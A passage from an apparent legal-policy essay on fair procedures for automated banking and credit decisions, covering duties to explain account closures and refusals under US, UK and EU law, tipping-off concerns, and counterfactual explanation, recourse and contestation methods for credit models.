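Justice Janice Rogers Brown's dissent in *Potvin* argued that such duties belong with monopolies. The old rule that innkeepers must serve travellers, she wrote, arose when the next inn was miles away along roads full of robbers. MetLife, by contrast, would lose business to competitors if it foolishly excluded doctors whom patients wanted. She also objected that insurers could not predict when they were powerful enough to owe a hearing, and might have to offer one to everybody. She asked why doctors should get a hearing when textile workers and bank employees could lose their jobs without one.

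Competition protects customers whom other firms recognise as valuable, but it works poorly when those firms see the same marker or use the same model. A bank also loses little business by mistreating a customer with a small balance. Her complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a rule that depends on each bank's power over each customer would be hard to apply, particularly for software. Legislators could avoid this problem by tying the duty to the type of decision, for example by applying it to any fraud marker or any freeze lasting more than two days.

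The California cases also give existing members more protection than new applicants. That distinction fits banking well, because existing customers rely on their accounts.

### The state's part in screening

Under the US *state action* doctrine, the Constitution's due process guarantee applies only to acts for which the government is responsible. Verkuil's *Privatizing Due Process* (2005) compares two cases in which utilities disconnected customers for not paying. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the Supreme Court found no state action, although the state regulated the private company as a monopoly. In *Memphis Light v. Craft*, the utility was publicly owned and its customers did have a right to due process, although losing electricity affects a family in much the same way whoever owns the utility.

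Banks are in a similar position to the private utility, and US courts are even less likely to treat an ordinary account closure as state action. Regulating a company doesn't by itself make its decisions state action. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. If Sanchez-Adams is right that banks needn't freeze or close accounts on suspicion, US law doesn't coerce or encourage those decisions to that degree.

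The third premise is therefore partly true as a moral claim but usually fails as a constitutional one. The government requires the monitoring and sets penalties that make leniency dangerous for banks, and until 2025 its examiners also assessed banks for reputation risk. But it leaves the final decision to the bank. If an official ordered a particular closure, the customer would have a stronger constitutional argument, though this could be difficult to prove.

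Other laws can still impose fair procedures. After basketball coach Jerry Tarkanian lost his job under pressure from the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association was not a state actor. Tarkanian returned to state court, and the NCAA paid him a substantial settlement in 1998. By then it had commissioned a review of its procedures and adopted most of the recommendations. Verkuil adds that private universities generally give students and staff much the same disciplinary procedures as public ones.

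Consumer law offers another route. According to Citron and Pasquale, the FTC brought an unfairness case in 2008 against CompuCredit, a card company that had reduced customers' credit using an undisclosed model that penalised them for paying for personal counselling. American bank customers are more likely to gain hearing rights through new consumer legislation than through a change in constitutional doctrine.

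### Who pays for mistakes and for hearings

An innocent customer can sometimes prevent a false flag by warning the bank about a large payment or supplying documents promptly, but they can't correct a false record they don't know exists or change a model they have never seen. The bank is usually better placed to prevent the mistake, but it has little reason to spend money preventing losses that fall on somebody else.

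At the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, 67,900 are flagged, so a £10 call about each would cost £679,000, or about 7p for each of the bank's accounts. Clearing half of the 49,900 innocent customers would save them about £10 million if ten days without an account costs each of them £400. If 5% of the 18,000 real fraudsters convince the caller that they are innocent and steal £1,000 each, that adds £900,000 in losses and brings the total cost to about £1.6 million, far less than the benefit. But the bank or the fraud victims pay the £1.6 million, and the innocent customers receive most of the £10 million. A bank that considers only its own costs may therefore decide against the calls.

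Full hearings would cost £34 million at £500 each, and most disputes about a payment don't need lawyers or witnesses. If banks had to hold an expensive hearing before closing an account, they would also have a reason not to open accounts for people who seem likely to need one. Recent immigrants and small charities could lose more from being refused accounts than they gained from the hearings.

Cheap procedures can be useless, however, if the customer has no evidence to support a challenge. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithmic decisions and classified how much evidence the challengers obtained. Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they obtained at least some evidence, but in only one of 11 when they obtained none. These figures greatly exaggerate the effect of evidence, because strong cases are more likely to reach a lawyer, last long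 enough to obtain documents and end in a settlement. One researcher also classified all the cases, and counted challengers as having partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim. Still, a customer told only that a bank has "concerns" can't know whether to send an invoice, a passport or a police report.

### Secrecy and criminals

Evidence that would help an innocent customer might also help a criminal avoid the next flag. If a bank reveals that it stops payments above £900 to new payees, fraudsters will send £890. The bank may also have to protect someone who reported the customer, or keep a report to the authorities confidential.

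These reasons justify withholding some facts from the customer, but not from every reviewer. In *DRN-6213737*, PayPal permanently limited Mr A's account without telling him all its reasons. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted this, but said PayPal still had to give the ombudsman enough information to judge the complaint. The ombudsman then examined the reasons and found for PayPal. A reviewer with this information can check whether the evidence exists and supports the decision.

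A serious weakness of the arrangement is that Mr A could not respond to evidence he hadn't seen, and a reviewer may not know which innocent explanation to look for. Friendly ranked knowing the opposing evidence fifth, ahead of having a lawyer. A bank could often share the substance of the evidence without revealing its detection method, for example by identifying the disputed deposit and asking who sent it and why. A real fraudster already knows about the deposit, so asking about it reveals much less than disclosing the model's rules would.

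Platforms face the same problem in disputes that have little to do with financial crime. Van Loo's *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* describes platforms as private courthouses, citing disputes between consumers and outside merchants on Amazon. Showing a merchant a customer's complaint about a faulty product normally reveals nothing useful about fraud detection, and in those cases the platform has no good security reason to keep the accusation vague.

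### The right to a basic account

European law already reflects much of the argument for personal current accounts. A 2014 EU directive gives people legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and those with no fixed address, a right to a payment account with basic features, which lets them deposit and withdraw cash, make transfers and pay by card. The UK's basic bank accounts come from its own version of these rules, which it adopted as an EU member and has kept.

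The directive limits closures as well as refusals. A bank can end the contract if, for example, the customer deliberately used the account for illegal purposes, gave false information to obtain it, or made no transactions for more than two years. On the ordinary meaning of "deliberately", the student who unknowingly forwarded stolen money has not given the bank this ground for closing her account, though the bank might still have to act under anti-money-laundering law.

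Even when a customer has a legal right to a bank account, the bank must refuse to open one if doing so would breach anti-money-laundering rules, and the customer may not be able to tell whether the bank has applied those rules correctly. The right also doesn't guarantee access to the money during an investigation, so a customer who has an account may still be unable to use it to buy food.

It also offers no credit and no right to sell on a marketplace or take card payments. The largest omission is business banking, because the directive protects only consumers. A sole trader who loses a business account may be able to get a basic personal one, but its terms may not allow business use. Mrs R's company would have had no right to a basic account if NatWest had closed its account, even though the FCA describes such accounts as necessary for businesses too.

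## Telling people that they were refused and why

Judge Friendly ranked notice of a decision and its grounds second among the elements of a fair hearing, because people can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. Companies have to give this notice for only some decisions. Most of the duties weaken or disappear when the company suspects fraud, which is when an innocent person most needs to know what to disprove.

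| Decision | Must the operator give a reason? | What if it suspects fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| A US lender refuses credit | Yes | The duty still applies |
| A US bank closes an account | Usually not | It may explain but doesn't have to |
| A UK provider closes an account opened since 28 April 2026 | Yes, with 90 days' notice | It often owes neither |
| A company in the EU makes an important automated decision about a person | On request | National law can limit the answer |
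| An EU lender relies on a credit-scoring system covered by the AI Act | On request, once the rules apply | Fraud-detection systems fall outside the duty |

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, whatever information the lender used. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to announce its decision, and it must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Businesses with revenues of $1 million or less have much the same right as consumers, but larger ones have to ask for the reasons. A lender may also have to send a notice when it closes a credit card account or cuts its limit, but usually not when it declines a single purchase.

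Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

When a lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau, give the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment can find the error this way. Because the law concerns reports rather than loans, it also covers a bank that refuses a checking account over a ChexSystems file, though not one that acts only on its own fraud model.

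Neither law has a general exception for suspected fraud. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan because a payslip looks forged. The lender doesn't have to accuse the applicant of forgery, but it must give a specific and accurate reason, for example that it couldn't verify the applicant's income. An honest applicant can then offer a tax return or the employer's phone number, while a forger learns little except that the lender didn't accept the payslip.

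### Finding the reasons in a model

When a lender scores applicants by adding up points, it can find its reasons for a refusal by looking at where the applicant lost points relative to other applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Here is an invented applicant who needs 600 points and gets 585.

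| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 150 | 155 | 190 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 140 | 165 | 170 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 140 | 145 |
| Recent credit applications | 165 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 585 | 602 | 655 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost the most points on her card balances (25) and her short credit history (10). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on missed payments (40) and card balances (30). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send her either of two accurate notices.

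The newer models based on decision trees are harder to explain because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a typical approved applicant scores 640. Giving that person our applicant's short history would lower the score to 630, and giving them her high card balances instead would lower it to 620. Giving them both would lower it to 570, because high balances reduce the score much more for a new borrower. The two separate drops add up to only 30 of the 70 points lost.

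One common solution is to calculate *Shapley values*, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. The short history costs 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, while the balances cost 20 or 60:

history = (10 + 50) / 2 = 30

balances = (20 + 60) / 2 = 40

The lender would list the balances first. That is a reasonable summary, but it was the combination that hurt her, and a standard list of reasons has no entry for combinations. The answer also depends on which applicant the lender treats as typical, just as it did with the points.

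In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a model if it was too complicated for them to give specific and accurate reasons. The following year, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms when nothing on it matched the real reason. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

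The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* records that it withdrew 66 other documents at the same time, including an advisory opinion about people whose lender revokes their existing credit or worsens its terms. Withdrawing the 2022 circular doesn't by itself cancel the 2023 one. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawals did not change.

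In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable expects enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders do. But applicants have lost a clear official answer to a lender that says its model is too complex to explain.

### Closed accounts in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't require a bank to explain why it closed a checking account, because a checking account is not credit. One customer received seven letters closing ten Bank of America accounts. None of the letters gave a reason, and the customer had no general federal right to one.

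Banks often had another explanation for their silence. If they suspect a crime, they may have to file a suspicious activity report, and federal law forbids them to reveal that the report exists. An employee who isn't sure what might reveal a report is therefore safest saying nothing. A suspect who learned of a report could move money, destroy evidence or flee, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Regulators Clarify*. Disclosure could also endanger the person who filed the report and make banks less willing to file others.

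FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and four banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* on 2 September 2026, after commenters on a 2025 consultation about reducing payment fraud asked them to clarify what banks could tell customers. They said the secrecy rule protects a suspicious activity report and anything that would reveal it, but not "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents". A bank can tell a customer that it is restricting or closing an account over suspected fraud, and can discuss the date and amount of a suspicious payment and the parties to it. It can also ask where money came from and what it was for.

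The agencies also recognized that a customer who knows the rules may guess from these facts that the bank has filed a report, but disclosing these facts alone doesn't count as revealing the report.

None of this changed the law. FinCEN's regulation already excluded the underlying facts from the secrecy rule, and the agencies cite a final rule from 2010. Secrecy was therefore a poor reason to tell customers nothing, since for well over a decade a bank could have told an innocent customer which deposit worried it.

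The statement also confirms that banks may discuss the same facts with other banks. This could help them catch a fraudster who moves from bank to bank, but it also lets a bank share its suspicions about a customer without ever telling the customer what they are.

Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, another law firm's analysis, stresses that banks still have no duty to explain and no guaranteed protection if they say too much. But it warns that they can no longer cite report secrecy as a reason for saying nothing to an examiner, a customer or a court. Morrison Foerster advises banks to rewrite their closure letters around the underlying facts. Sensible banks may do so, though a bank that fears lawsuits more than complaints could still prefer a letter that gives no reason.

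### Whether banks should have to explain

Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that US regulators should turn this permission into a duty. The best argument for doing so is that banks that can choose will explain less than they should, because, as with calls to flagged customers, the bank bears the cost and innocent customers get most of the benefit.

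American lenders also show that a duty to explain refusals can coexist with secrecy. A bank that suspects mortgage fraud may have to file a suspicious activity report and refuse the loan, but it must still give the applicant specific reasons without mentioning the report. It is hard to see why the same bank could not do this when it refuses someone a checking account. The lending rules allow bland reasons such as "unable to verify income", but an honest applicant can still work out from that which documents to send.

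Banks have some good objections to giving written reasons. Customers can challenge a written reason in court, so lawyers may reduce every reason to a stock phrase. Staff who write thousands of letters will sometimes reveal a report by accident, which breaches the secrecy rule. Some banks may avoid customers whose accounts they might later have to close. A determined fraudster could also open several accounts and compare the letters.

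Cost is a weaker objection. The British government expected its new closure rules, which include a duty to give reasons, to cost all payment providers together £76.1 million over ten years, or less than £8 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). The estimate covers reading the rules and updating policies and systems, but not any extra fraud. The government also expected only modest benefits: a better experience for customers whose accounts were closed, and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence.

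On balance, there is a strong case for requiring a bank to identify the transaction or behaviour that led to the closure and to say what evidence would help, but not to reveal how it detected the problem. Regulators could reduce the risk of accidental disclosure by publishing model wording and protecting banks that use it in good faith.

### Account closures in the United Kingdom

Britain has gone further, but only for contracts that customers enter into on or after 28 April 2026. Under the old rules, a payment provider could usually close an open-ended account with two months' notice and no reason. For the newer contracts, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires at least 90 days' notice and a reason "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. The provider must also explain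 how to complain to it and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) points out that the rules apply to online payment processors and e-money firms as well as banks.

HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* (2023) explained what the government meant by a specific reason. Telling a customer only that they broke the "Acceptable Use Policy" would not be enough, because the customer wouldn't know which part they broke or how. Standard reason codes are acceptable if they are specific. A bank that drops a type of customer because of cost or reputation has to say so.

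This last requirement matters for the account closures that the OCC found in the United States, which were made for political and reputational reasons. DLA Piper notes that the British rules have no exception for managing credit or reputational risk. If a bank has to admit that it closed a lawful firearms dealer's account to avoid bad publicity, the dealer can at least dispute that reason.

Most existing customers get none of these protections. Someone whose wages have been paid into the same account since 2010 still gets two months' notice and no legal right to a reason, while someone who opened an account last month gets the full protection. It will take years for the new rules to reach most long-standing customers. In 2023 ministers urged providers to adopt the changes early, but could not force them to.

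The closure rules also don't apply to freezes. Older rules cover blocked cards and refused payments, and they generally require a reason unless giving one would be unlawful or, for a blocked card, would compromise security. A company that is neither a charity nor a *micro-enterprise* (broadly, a business with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) can sign away its rights under the new rules. DLA Piper describes this opt-out as the most obvious way for providers to limit the rules' effect on merchants.

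#### When the provider suspects a crime

A provider doesn't have to give notice or a reason if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime, which includes fraud and money laundering. The wording doesn't require the account holder to have known about the crime. The student who unknowingly forwarded stolen money could therefore lose a new account without notice or explanation, although she would have a good answer if the bank asked her about it.

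The government's first draft required a reasonable *belief*. Firms objected that this would be too hard to meet, given the lower thresholds in financial-crime law, and the Treasury changed belief to suspicion. Suspicion is a much lower standard. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that it requires only a possibility that is "more than fanciful". At the hypothetical bank with ten million accounts, a flagged account has a 26.5% chance of being fraudulent, which is too low to support a belief that it is fraudulent but high enough to support a suspicion.

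If a flag alone counts as reasonable grounds, the bank could close all 67,900 flagged accounts without explanation, and 73% of those customers would be innocent. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted a flag as reasonable grounds in the Kroo case, but that case concerned the bank's own terms and a block lasting less than a day. The ombudsman should require more for a permanent closure, because a bank normally has time to review what its software flagged before it closes an account.

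Other exceptions could affect innocent people. A provider doesn't have to give notice if it can't complete the customer checks that anti-money-laundering law requires, so someone who misses a request for documents in an app they rarely open could lose their account without warning. The provider can also skip the notice if immigration law requires the closure or if certain authorities order it. If a customer harasses staff, or obtained the account by giving incorrect information that affected the decision, the provider can close the account without 90 days' notice but must still promptly explain why.

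The new regulations also give rights to applicants for basic bank accounts. If a designated bank gives a reason for refusing an applicant, the reason must be specific unless that would be unlawful. When the bank notifies applicants of a refusal, it must also tell them how to complain and that they can go to the ombudsman. The regulations give no similar right to applicants refused an ordinary current account.

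The rules therefore give the most help to customers who object to their bank's policy, and the least to those whose bank wrongly suspects them of fraud.

### Explanations on request in the European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation made an important decision about them by automated means, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to reply. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, lawyers disagreed over whether Article 15 gave people a right to an explanation.

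The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked the scoring company how it had reached that result. The court held that the scoring company had to explain, in a way she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet this duty by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

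The scoring company argued that its methods were trade secrets, but the court ruled that it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. PayPal similarly gave the Financial Ombudsman Service reasons that it had withheld from Mr A, but in the EU the reviewer can order the company to tell the customer more.

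Article 15 covers fraud flags as well as credit scores if the decision is important and sufficiently automated. (Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts decisions made without real human involvement.) But EU countries can limit this right of access to protect criminal investigations, and their anti-money-laundering laws often do. Only people have the right, so a company such as Mrs R's could not use it to learn why a bank kept flagging its payments.

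A right to an explanation on request is most useful to people who already know that software judged them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumers' federation, therefore recommends that companies offer explanations without waiting for a request. For refusals this would add little work, since the company has to contact the applicant anyway.

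#### The AI Act's narrower right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when an employee makes the final decision.

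Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, according to the text on SpringLex. It also excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a typical face match for a new bank account.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would keep these exclusions broad. The law firm William Fry's summary, *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, explains that a system stays outside the high-risk category if its main purpose is to detect fraud. Anti-money-laundering systems normally stay outside too, unless the supplier also intends them to assess credit. Classification depends mainly on the purpose the supplier states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising.

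An applicant's right to an explanation could therefore depend on which system refused them. Suppose a lender runs a fraud check before its credit model. Article 86 can apply if the credit model refuses a genuine applicant, but not if the fraud check does, even though the applicant still doesn't get the loan and faces a more serious accusation. Suppliers whose products both assess credit and detect fraud also have a reason to describe them as fraud detection.

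It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. Article 86 isn't in any of those sections, so it appears to have applied since August. But the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of them, and until that rule applies, a lender can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

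The amended Article 111 strengthens the lender's argument. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a credit model that a lender uses today, even after December 2027, as long as its design stayed the same. New copies of the same model would also be exempt. A court might read the article more narrowly, but for now, applicants in the EU are better off relying on the GDPR.

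### What a bank can say without helping fraudsters

The laws on both sides of the Atlantic leave banks with a dilemma, often called *tipping off*. An explanation that helps an honest customer respond may warn a criminal, and the bank usually can't tell which one it is writing to.

A bank reveals little by asking a customer about their own transactions if it doesn't disclose its detection methods or any report to the authorities. Once the bank has frozen the account, the customer knows that something is wrong the next time their card fails, so a letter that identifies the payment reveals much less than it would have before the freeze. A freeze would also prevent investigators from watching the account without alerting anyone.

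A bank can reveal that it has reported a customer by refusing to explain why it closed the account. Imagine that a bank closes 1,000 accounts and has filed reports about 400 of the customers. If it explains only the other 600 closures, the 400 can infer that they were reported. If it sends all 1,000 the same kind of factual letter, they can't tell whether they were reported. The British exception has this weakness, because a customer who loses a new account without notice or a reason can guess that the provider may suspect a crime. That is enough to warn a guilty customer, but an innocent customer still doesn't know what to disprove.

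Take the student who answered an online job advertisement, and suppose that she banks in the United States. On 3 March she receives $1,850 from a building supplier she has never heard of, and the next day she tries to send $1,800 of it abroad. Her bank stops the transfer and freezes the account, which also holds $640 of her wages. A typical bad letter would read:

> Following a review, we have decided to close your account in line with our terms and conditions. We cannot discuss this decision further.

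It protects the bank's secrets, but she can't tell whether the problem is her passport, her wages or the new job. She may even take the next payment into another account. A better letter would read:

> On 3 March your account received $1,850 from Harlow Building Supplies. On 4 March you tried to send $1,800 to an account abroad. We suspect that someone obtained the $1,850 by fraud, so we have stopped the transfer and are holding that money. You can still use the other $640 in your account. We plan to close the account on 4 April. Before then, please tell us why you received this payment and who asked you to send it on. A contract, an invoice or messages from that person would help. A member of staff will read your reply and answer within five working days. Criminals sometimes offer people online jobs moving money, without telling them that it is stolen. If this may have happened to you, please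 keep the messages and do not accept any more payments.

The regulators' list of messages that banks can normally send covers the suspicion of fraud, the questions about the payment and the warning about money mules. The letter doesn't mention a report, a score or a rule, and it doesn't reveal whether the supplier complained or the bank's software noticed the pattern first.

A guilty customer does learn a little from it. They could guess that forwarding money abroad the next day looks suspicious, but banks already publish that warning. They could also send a forged contract, which generative AI has made easier to produce. The bank should therefore call the building supplier on a number it finds itself and compare the supplier's explanation with the customer's, rather than accept a document because it looks convincing.

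Some letters should give less detail. If an account holder's partner had reported the payment, even a hint about the source could put the partner in danger. In its 2023 policy, the Treasury accepted that providers may need to limit an explanation that could lead to serious harm. The bank in that case could still name the payment and ask about it, because the question would not reveal who had reported it.

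## Explaining a decision, changing it and contesting it

An applicant who knows why a lender refused her may still want to know how to get approved next time, and whether the refusal was a mistake. The steps that would get her a better decision in future are called *recourse*, and a claim that the decision was wrong and should be reversed is called *contestation*. Companies and lawmakers often treat an explanation as if it provided both.

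| | Explanation | Recourse | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did this happen? | What would get a better result next time? | Was the decision wrong? |
| Assumption | None | The decision was correct | The decision may be wrong |
| Refused borrower | "Your debts are too high" | "Pay off $2,250 and reapply" | "That debt belongs to someone else" |
| Frozen account | "We suspect this payment" | Little to offer | "Here is the invoice for it" |

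A borrower whose file wrongly includes a stranger's debt can get the mistake corrected only by contesting the decision. An explanation would describe the file accurately, and advice on changing the decision would be to pay a debt she doesn't owe.

Recourse works poorly for fraud flags because an honest customer has no dishonest behaviour to change, and advice on getting the next payment through would mostly help criminals.

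### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the facts that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a lender that refuses an applicant earning £30,000 but would have approved her at £45,000. They hoped these explanations would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones later, without forcing companies to reveal how their models work.

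Their method searches for an altered applicant, x′, who is as similar as possible to the real one, x, but gets the desired score, y′. It minimises

λ[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model and λ is the penalty for missing the desired score. The software raises λ until the score is close enough. The distance, d, adds up the changes after dividing each one by how much that fact typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and card balances by £4,000, then raising income by £15,000 counts as 1.5 and cutting balances by £2,000 counts as 0.5. If either change would win approval, the search picks the second.

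The formula does not check whether a person can make the change it produces. One test model predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For the Black students in the example, the search returned both a different exam score and being white. No student could follow that advice, but it is good evidence for a complaint because it shows that the model's prediction depended on race.

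Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes that a person can actually make. Their method looks for the action, a, that minimises

cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x),

where A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x. That set excludes becoming younger, for example. In their invented case, a refused borrower could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, by reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

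For linear models such as logistic regression, the method can also prove that no permitted action would change the decision. The applicant who scored 585 points and needed 600 has recourse if paying off her cards would add 30 points. If it would add only 10 and she can change nothing else, she has no recourse, though she would have had it with a cut-off of 595. A lender can therefore take away people's recourse just by raising its cut-off.

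Good advice should also make the borrower more likely to repay. Opening an empty savings account might raise her score without doing that. Paying off her cards would probably help, but if she emptied her savings to do it, she could lose the points she had gained. Simple methods miss this effect because they treat each fact about her as independent of the others.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a mistake

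An explanation sometimes seems to prove the model wrong, for example by implying that asking for slightly more money makes someone a better risk. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a standard German dataset of 1,000 loans. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

Suppose the right decision is the same for both amounts. The tree approved one and refused the other, so one of those decisions is wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the tree was right to refuse the real application. The counterfactual shows only that the tree makes an error somewhere near the applicant. Most models do, so this is weak evidence about any one decision.

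The example was also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the applicant who needed the smallest change out of all those refused. Their decision tree was correct for only 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. The example shows that such oddities can happen, but not how often a working lender's model produces them.

They reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods. *LIME* makes many small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple linear formula to the model's estimates, which shows whether each fact pushed the estimate up or down. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and her chance rises with income. A faulty model puts it at 80% and lowers the estimate as income rises. LIME would expose the faulty relationship, but if the lender's cut-off is 50%, approving her is still the right decision because her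 true chance is also above it.

*Anchors* looks for a set of conditions that almost always leads to the same decision. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan lasting more than 31.5 months. If good savings should outweigh a long loan, the tree was wrong about the ten applicants in that group who had good savings. But an applicant without savings can't use their cases to show that the tree was wrong about her.

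Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a person who wants a decision reversed needs evidence about the decision itself. They identify three kinds: wrong records, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts the model left out.

### Wrong records

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. Suppose she pays £1,200 a month towards debts and the bank's limit is 40% of income. The bank has recorded her monthly income as £2,400, so her payments appear to take 50% of it. She actually earns £3,600, so they take 33%, and the bank would approve her if it corrected the error.

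The bank can't easily dismiss this evidence. If it trusts its system's answer for someone who earns £3,600, it has to accept that it should have approved Aisha. It could reply that the system is unreliable at that income, but then it would have to explain why it uses the system.

If Aisha had earned £2,700, the record would still have been wrong, but her ratio would have been 44% and the bank would still have refused her. She therefore needs to know what the bank recorded and what the system would decide with the correct figure. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people both pieces of information.

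A counterfactual explanation might not help her find the mistake. If the bank said it would have approved her with a ratio below 40%, she could calculate her ratio and notice the error. But the bank might tell her, just as truthfully, that a larger deposit would have been enough. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm their records, which is cheaper and more reliable than hoping an explanation will mention the faulty entry.

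### When equally good models disagree

Model developers make many choices that the data can't settle, such as the random starting point for training. That is how predictive multiplicity arises.

Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only these choices, and 38 of them approve an applicant. If her true features warrant approval, the other 62 models are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 38 are wrong. At least 38% of the models are therefore wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as

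P(error) ≥ min(a, 1 − a),

where *a* is the share of equally good models that would approve her. Here the estimated bound is min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

The 0.38 bound applies to the chance that a model drawn at random makes a mistake about her, before anyone looks at which answer it gave. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong. If her features warrant refusal, the lender's decision was correct and the 38 approving models were mistaken. The bound would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused, although she would then have a better argument for reversal. The lender should therefore tell her how the models split, as well as the bound.

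The bound assumes that the lender's records are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Testing too few models tends to make the bound look too low. If the true split is even and the lender tests only two models, they will agree half the time, so the estimated bound will average 0.25 instead of 0.5. A bound of zero doesn't prove that a decision is right, because 100 models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

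The reason for the disagreement also matters. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least about a 97% chance of repaying. For one applicant, the models' estimates might all lie between 96% and 98%, which makes her a borderline case. Since the lender roughly breaks even at its cut-off, approving her would cost it very little. For another applicant, the estimates might run from 80% to 99.9% because the models have learned too little about people like him, so the lender should ask for more information.

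Freiesleben and colleagues say that multiplicity can be enough to reverse a decision. It is a better reason to review a refusal than to approve the applicant automatically, because automatic approval would just give a lower cut-off to everyone on whom the models disagree. The researchers don't measure how often real lenders' models disagree. A large lender should be able to afford this comparison, because it could train the models once and run every refused applicant through all of them, but it would also need to check that each model was fair.

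### Facts the model never saw

A decision can fit all the facts in the model and still be wrong because of a fact outside it. A freelancer's bank records might show three months of low income but not the two-year contract she has just signed. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. If X is the set of features in the model and E is the extra evidence, it overrules the decision when

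d(X) ≠ d(X, E).

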